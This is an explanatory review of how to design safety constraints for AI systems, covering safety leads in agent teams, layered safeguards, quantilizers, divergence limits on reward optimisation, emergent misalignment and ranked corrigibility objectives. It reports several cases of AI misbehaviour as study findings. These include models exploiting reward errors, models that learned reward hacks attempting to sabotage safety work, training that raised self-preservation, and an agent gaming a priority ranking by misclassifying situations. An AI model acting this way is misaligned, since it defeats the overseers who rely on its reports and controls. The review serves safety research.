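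With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. The gap between teams and single agents did not consistently grow or shrink with capability.

Srinivasan and colleagues added reviewers for each coder's work, and in some versions told them to consider the safety of the whole system, but the gap usually remained. On the sepsis task, it worked better to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, or to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. Averaged over the models, the safety lead raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points, the specification by 15, and both together by 32.

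The combined gain from the safety lead and the specification is smaller than the sum of their separate gains, so their effects partly overlapped or the results came close to the maximum. The two measures still seem to have worked in different ways. With a safety lead, agents more often tested the complete program, noticed that it missed patients and tried to fix it. These three behaviours statistically account for 76% of the lead's benefit but only 6% of the specification's. The combination was also the most reliable choice across models. However, the two goals conflict, so its benefit is a shift towards safety that would also lead the hospital to give more unnecessary treatment.

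### Why engineers still check the parts

The main reply to Leveson's view is that nobody can rely only on tests of whole systems. Ten safeguards with two settings each have 1,024 combinations, and running an experiment of Gomez's size on each combination would take 368,640 runs. When a whole system fails, engineers also have to find out which part to change. Leveson's own method also sets requirements for each component, which it derives from what the whole system must never do. The disagreement is about whether meeting component requirements is enough, especially if engineers wrote them without considering the rest of the system.

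Spera's model also supports the reply. If a set of abilities is safe, every smaller set within it is safe too. So if one agent can leak the files by itself, every team that includes it can too. A quick check on one agent can show that a whole team is unsafe, but it can never show that a team is safe.

A safeguard that performs badly alone may still add protection when combined with others, so a developer who keeps only safeguards with good individual scores could discard a useful one. Yang also tested a crude filter of 50 patterns, which by itself missed 86% of the actions it should have blocked. For each set of three AI judges, however, the filter stopped two or three actions that the judges had failed to stop. This count does not treat a referral to a human as stopping an action.

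## When is one well-chosen constraint better than many?

Even a crude extra safeguard can catch something the others miss. But one constraint can be enough if it controls something every harmful route needs. Examples are when the routes are complements, or when a lake's algae depend on phosphorus from outside. A designer has to know the routes to choose such a constraint.

Other arguments for a single constraint do not depend on that knowledge. A limit on optimization itself might cover harms that nobody has listed, and training one good trait might improve many others. Extra constraints also have drawbacks.

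### Choosing from the top of a trusted distribution

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, an alternative to a maximizer. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what people usually do in the same job, ranks the actions by expected score, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

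Suppose the shop in the marketing example has a million weekly message plans written by its past staff. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ keeps the 10,000 plans with the highest scores and picks one at random. Each of these plans has a one-in-10,000 chance of being picked, compared with one in a million in a random draw from the full file, so no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely.

In general, let $\gamma(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the trusted distribution, $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer, and $c(a) \ge 0$ the harm it does. Since $Q(a)$ is never more than $\gamma(a)/q$,

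$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted distribution. If $q = 0.01$ and one in a million plans drawn from that distribution would cause a disaster, the quantilizer chooses such a plan at most once in 10,000 choices on average.

The designer never has to specify $c$. The bound holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of, as long as the trusted distribution rarely causes them. It also holds however skilfully the quantilizer ranks the plans. But it weakens as the shop demands more performance. If scores in the file follow a bell curve, the trade-off looks like this:

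| Fraction $q$ | Average score, in standard deviations above the staff's average | Bound on the risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | one in a million |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | one in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | one in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | one in 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | about 5 | none |

Moving from the top 1% to the top 0.1% adds only 0.7 standard deviations but makes the bound ten times weaker. In the last row, the quantilizer picks the best recorded plan.

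*When to use quantilization* restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy scores higher under the same cap on how much more likely any action can become. It also describes cases where a quantilizer is the wrong choice. If hidden losses have a known limit, the agent may do better by maximizing. If hidden effects can be extremely good as well as extremely bad, only imitation gives a guarantee. The staff's plans might do little net harm only because rare large benefits offset rare large harms, and a quantilizer could keep the harms while losing the benefits.

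MIRI acknowledges that the method is also weak when decisions are repeated. If a disaster takes three choices in a row, each made with $q = 0.01$, the sequence can become $100^3$, or a million, times as likely as it was among the staff, so a one-in-a-million risk has no useful bound. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions but assumes that costs are independent.

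*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the questions of where a trusted distribution comes from and how to choose an acceptable level of risk. Human records are an obvious source, but they contain few examples of work people cannot yet do, the work for which a developer would most want a capable system.

### Limits on distance from a reference model

Developers of language models already use a related limit when they penalise KL divergence from a reference model. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) point out in *Correlated Proxies* that constrained reinforcement learning replaces the problem of designing a reward with that of specifying constraints and weights. A divergence limit doesn't require a list of harms, though in SocioHack it barely reduced the discovery of loopholes.

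The guarantee from a KL limit depends on how large the proxy's errors can be. If they lie in a range of width $M$, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that a KL divergence of $d$ can change the average gap between proxy and true reward by at most $M\sqrt{d/2}$. When both rewards run from 0 to 1, $M$ is at most 2, so a divergence of 0.02 allows a change of up to 0.2. At a divergence of 0.5, the bound reaches 1, the largest possible gap. Picking the best of 100 answers produces a divergence of about 3.6, so the bound is useless for ordinary amounts of optimization.

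If errors have no upper limit, a KL limit can fail completely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at almost no KL divergence, while its true quality is no better than the reference model's. The policy makes enormous errors in its own favour slightly more common. Suppose, as before, that the chance of an error larger than $t$ is $1/t^2$:

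| Errors that the policy makes more common | Old chance | New chance | KL divergence | Rise in average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | one in a million | one in 100 | 0.08 | 20 |
| Above 1 million | one in a trillion | one in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 20 |

The second policy gains as much as the first with a tiny fraction of the divergence. If the errors instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.08 could raise the average by at most 0.4. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

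They found little sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they examined. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high rewards. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by about 0.02, at a divergence of about 13. But they expect errors in real reward models not to be independent of quality, and they think future reward models could have heavier tails. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* objected that without independence the theory predicts almost nothing, since true quality might be as heavy-tailed as the error.

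A limit on KL divergence allows these policies because KL divergence averages over everything the model does. A quantilizer's cap would rule them out, since the first policy makes some outcomes 10,000 times as likely and the second makes some 10 million times as likely. Rényi divergences connect the two kinds of limit. At order 1 they equal KL divergence, and at infinite order they equal the logarithm of the largest factor by which any outcome's probability increases. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that limiting a Rényi divergence of any order above 1 keeps the rise in proxy reward finite for many heavy-tailed rewards. Their theorem requires the chance of a reward above $t$ to shrink at least as fast as $e^{-t^\theta}$ for some positive $\theta$, up to scaling, so it does not cover the $1/t^2$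 tail in the table.

They tested the idea on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, artificially stretching the rewards to make them heavy-tailed. The score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but usually rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties. However, they gave every penalty the same weight, and a Rényi divergence of higher order is never smaller than the KL divergence, so part of the improvement may come from a tighter overall limit.

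Choosing the best of $n$ answers makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely, so it also obeys a quantilizer's cap. The best of 100 has the same worst-case bound as a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$. This bound protects only against harms that are very rare to begin with. In the safety-filter example, 1% of answers were unsafe and passed the filter, and multiplying that by 100 allows a 100% chance of harm.

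Laidlaw and colleagues ask a different question, which is how much true reward a developer can count on. Suppose proxy and true reward have correlation $r$ under a base policy. A new policy raises the proxy reward by $\Delta\tilde R$ and the true reward by $\Delta R$. With $\tilde\sigma$ and $\sigma$ as the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy,

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta\tilde R}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

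Here $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, which penalises large increases in probability much more heavily than KL does. With $r = 0.8$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least half a standard deviation. With $\chi^2 = 4$, the same proxy gain does not guarantee any improvement. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) also proposes chi-squared divergence, for training on people's preferences.

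The constraint in the theorem limits changes in both the situations a policy reaches and the actions it takes. Laidlaw and colleagues show why this matters with a simulated insulin controller whose proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at every step changed each action only a little but moved patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. True reward was −72.6 thousand for the base policy and −599 thousand after unrestricted training. Limiting only the actions gave −74.8 thousand, while limiting situations and actions together gave −47.6 thousand. Each limit was set to the strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer normally cannot see.

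A limit on each step is equivalent to a limit on the overall change for a chatbot that answers once. But an agent that takes hundreds of steps can stay within the limit on each step and still make a very large change overall.

### When training one trait changes others

A trained network does not keep its behaviours separate, so strengthening one constraint can affect conduct that the constraint does not mention. Betley and colleagues (2025) found a harmful case, emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code then misbehaved in many unrelated areas.

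MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a similar link in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave models factual information about reward hacks, then trained them in environments where those hacks worked. The models began attempting to sabotage safety work at about the same time they learned to hack. A developer who fixes exploitable tests before training may therefore prevent harms unrelated to tests.

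A stricter rule may not have the same benefit. Misbehaviour spread less in Anthropic's experiments and in other work when the training prompts explicitly asked for it, a method called inoculation prompting. One explanation is that the prompt makes the misbehaviour less surprising, so training changes the model less. If so, banning hacks in the prompt while still rewarding them could make misbehaviour spread more, because the model would learn to disobey as well as to hack.

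The spread can also be beneficial. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one trained for equally long on the ordinary data in 44 of 53 other evaluations, and significantly worse in three.

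They then limited the new data to health conversations. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, and its score for avoiding reward hacks on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Strengthening good conduct in one area reduced bad conduct in another, which is the opposite of displacement.

The improvement came from the reward rather than the topics. The researchers found no significant gain when they kept the original mixed conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. The new model did refuse more often, with refusals rising from 13% to 24% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. Among cases where neither model refused, it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

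This does not show that one narrow rule can replace many, because the main training set covered fifteen traits and so was closer to a broad programme than to a single constraint. Across OpenAI's released models, the average correlation between alignment evaluations was about 0.1. These behaviours are linked, but too weakly for a good result on one to guarantee good results on the rest.

Training a trait that looks good can also do harm. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on 50 examples of one trait at a time and measured the effects on 23 others. Training for cooperation increased the models' compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations on a log-odds scale, and training them to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10. On average, the side effects of the methods they tried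 were about a quarter as large as the intended change.

Some of this effect comes from training itself rather than from the trait. In one of the models, training on other traits also raised harmful compliance, by 0.56 on average, and generally moved the model back towards its state before chat training. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some individual effects may be noise.

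A developer who strengthens one trait therefore needs to measure the others again. Forecasting the side effects is a poor substitute, since Claude Opus 5.5's predictions had a correlation of about 0.35 with the results. Repeating the same training on other models predicted the side effects better, with a correlation of 0.71, but takes much more work.

### What extra constraints cost

Each added rule is another one the model can break. If a model follows each of ten independent rules 90% of the time, it follows all ten only 35% of the time. *Curse of Instructions* (Harada et al., 2024) found that multiplying success rates in this way explained its results well. With ten simple instructions, GPT-4o followed all of them 15% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44%.

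Those figures alone don't justify having fewer rules, because a rule that a model follows 90% of the time is usually better than no rule, unless adding it makes the model follow the others less. Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) measured this effect more directly in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* They asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. At 500 words, the best model included only 68%, and models tended to favour instructions that came earlier in the list.

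The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones may handle longer lists. Including 500 required words is also harder in one respect than obeying 500 prohibitions, because most of the prohibitions would be irrelevant to any given task. The results are therefore stronger evidence against long lists of things a model must do than against long lists of things it must never do.

Extra safeguards can also cause accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that this is a particular danger in systems where parts interact unexpectedly and trouble spreads fast. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of zirconium lining that the designers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

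Scott Sagan, a political scientist, applied Perrow's argument to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The US Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so its crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base. In 1968, one of these bombers crashed a few miles away with nuclear weapons on board. If it had hit the radar or a bomb had exploded, commanders might have mistaken the accident for the kind of attack the bomber was there to report.

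Sagan's later paper, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), describes three ways redundancy can backfire. A new component can introduce a failure that defeats the others, people can neglect a duty because they expect someone else to perform it, and operators can take more risks because the system seems safer. Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments with AI teams fit the second, since appointing a safety lead worked better than adding reviewers.

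These cases show that a safeguard can do harm, but not how often. Suppose each safeguard independently misses 10% of dangerous actions and has a 0.5% chance of causing an equally bad accident itself. The total risk is about 10.5% with one safeguard, 2% with two, 1.6% with three, and 2% with four. The second safeguard greatly reduces the risk, the third reduces it slightly, and the fourth increases it. If each safeguard caused an accident only once in a million times, the fourth would still be worth adding. In multi-engine aircraft, for example, redundancy has done far more good than harm.

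### Ranking constraints in advance

A designer who needs several constraints can decide beforehand which one gives way. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a ranking to make an agent corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. The agent has five objectives in strict order:

1. Defer to the human.
2. Keep the off-switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
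4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

The agent compares its options on the first objective and uses each later one only to break ties. This removes the need to set a high enough penalty. A penalty of 2 dollars could not prevent a fifth email worth 3 dollars, but if the email cap ranked above revenue, no amount of revenue could justify that email. Nayebi proves that corrigible behaviour is optimal under the ranking, and that the bound on the chance of failure grows only linearly with errors in learning and planning.

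Strict rankings have a well-known problem because exact ties are rare when an agent has to estimate uncertain outcomes. An option that raised the off-switch's chance of working by one in a billion would beat every other option, even if it was useless for the task. Nayebi's safety objectives largely avoid this problem because they check the agent's next step rather than forecast the distant future. For example, waiting for approval passes the first check, and the agent can take an action once the human approves it. But checking single steps could miss harm that builds up over many acceptable steps, as with the insulin controller.

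Ranking the constraints also doesn't ensure that any action can satisfy them all. The database agent that took its system offline before running the tests would still have to break a rule, though the ranking would determine which one. Ranking doesn't make the measures more accurate either. If the agent judges truthfulness with a learned model and ranks that model's score above the task, no loss of task performance can stop the agent from exploiting the model's errors.

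The right order may also depend on the situation. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, agree that some constraints should not be traded off, so that a helpful answer never excuses a breach of privacy. But they argue that context determines which constraints apply and which take priority. A hospital assistant should normally keep a patient's records private, but might need to share them with a doctor treating the patient in an emergency. Letting the agent decide which situation it is in solves this, but also lets it get around the ranking by classifying an ordinary case as an emergency when it would gain from doing so.
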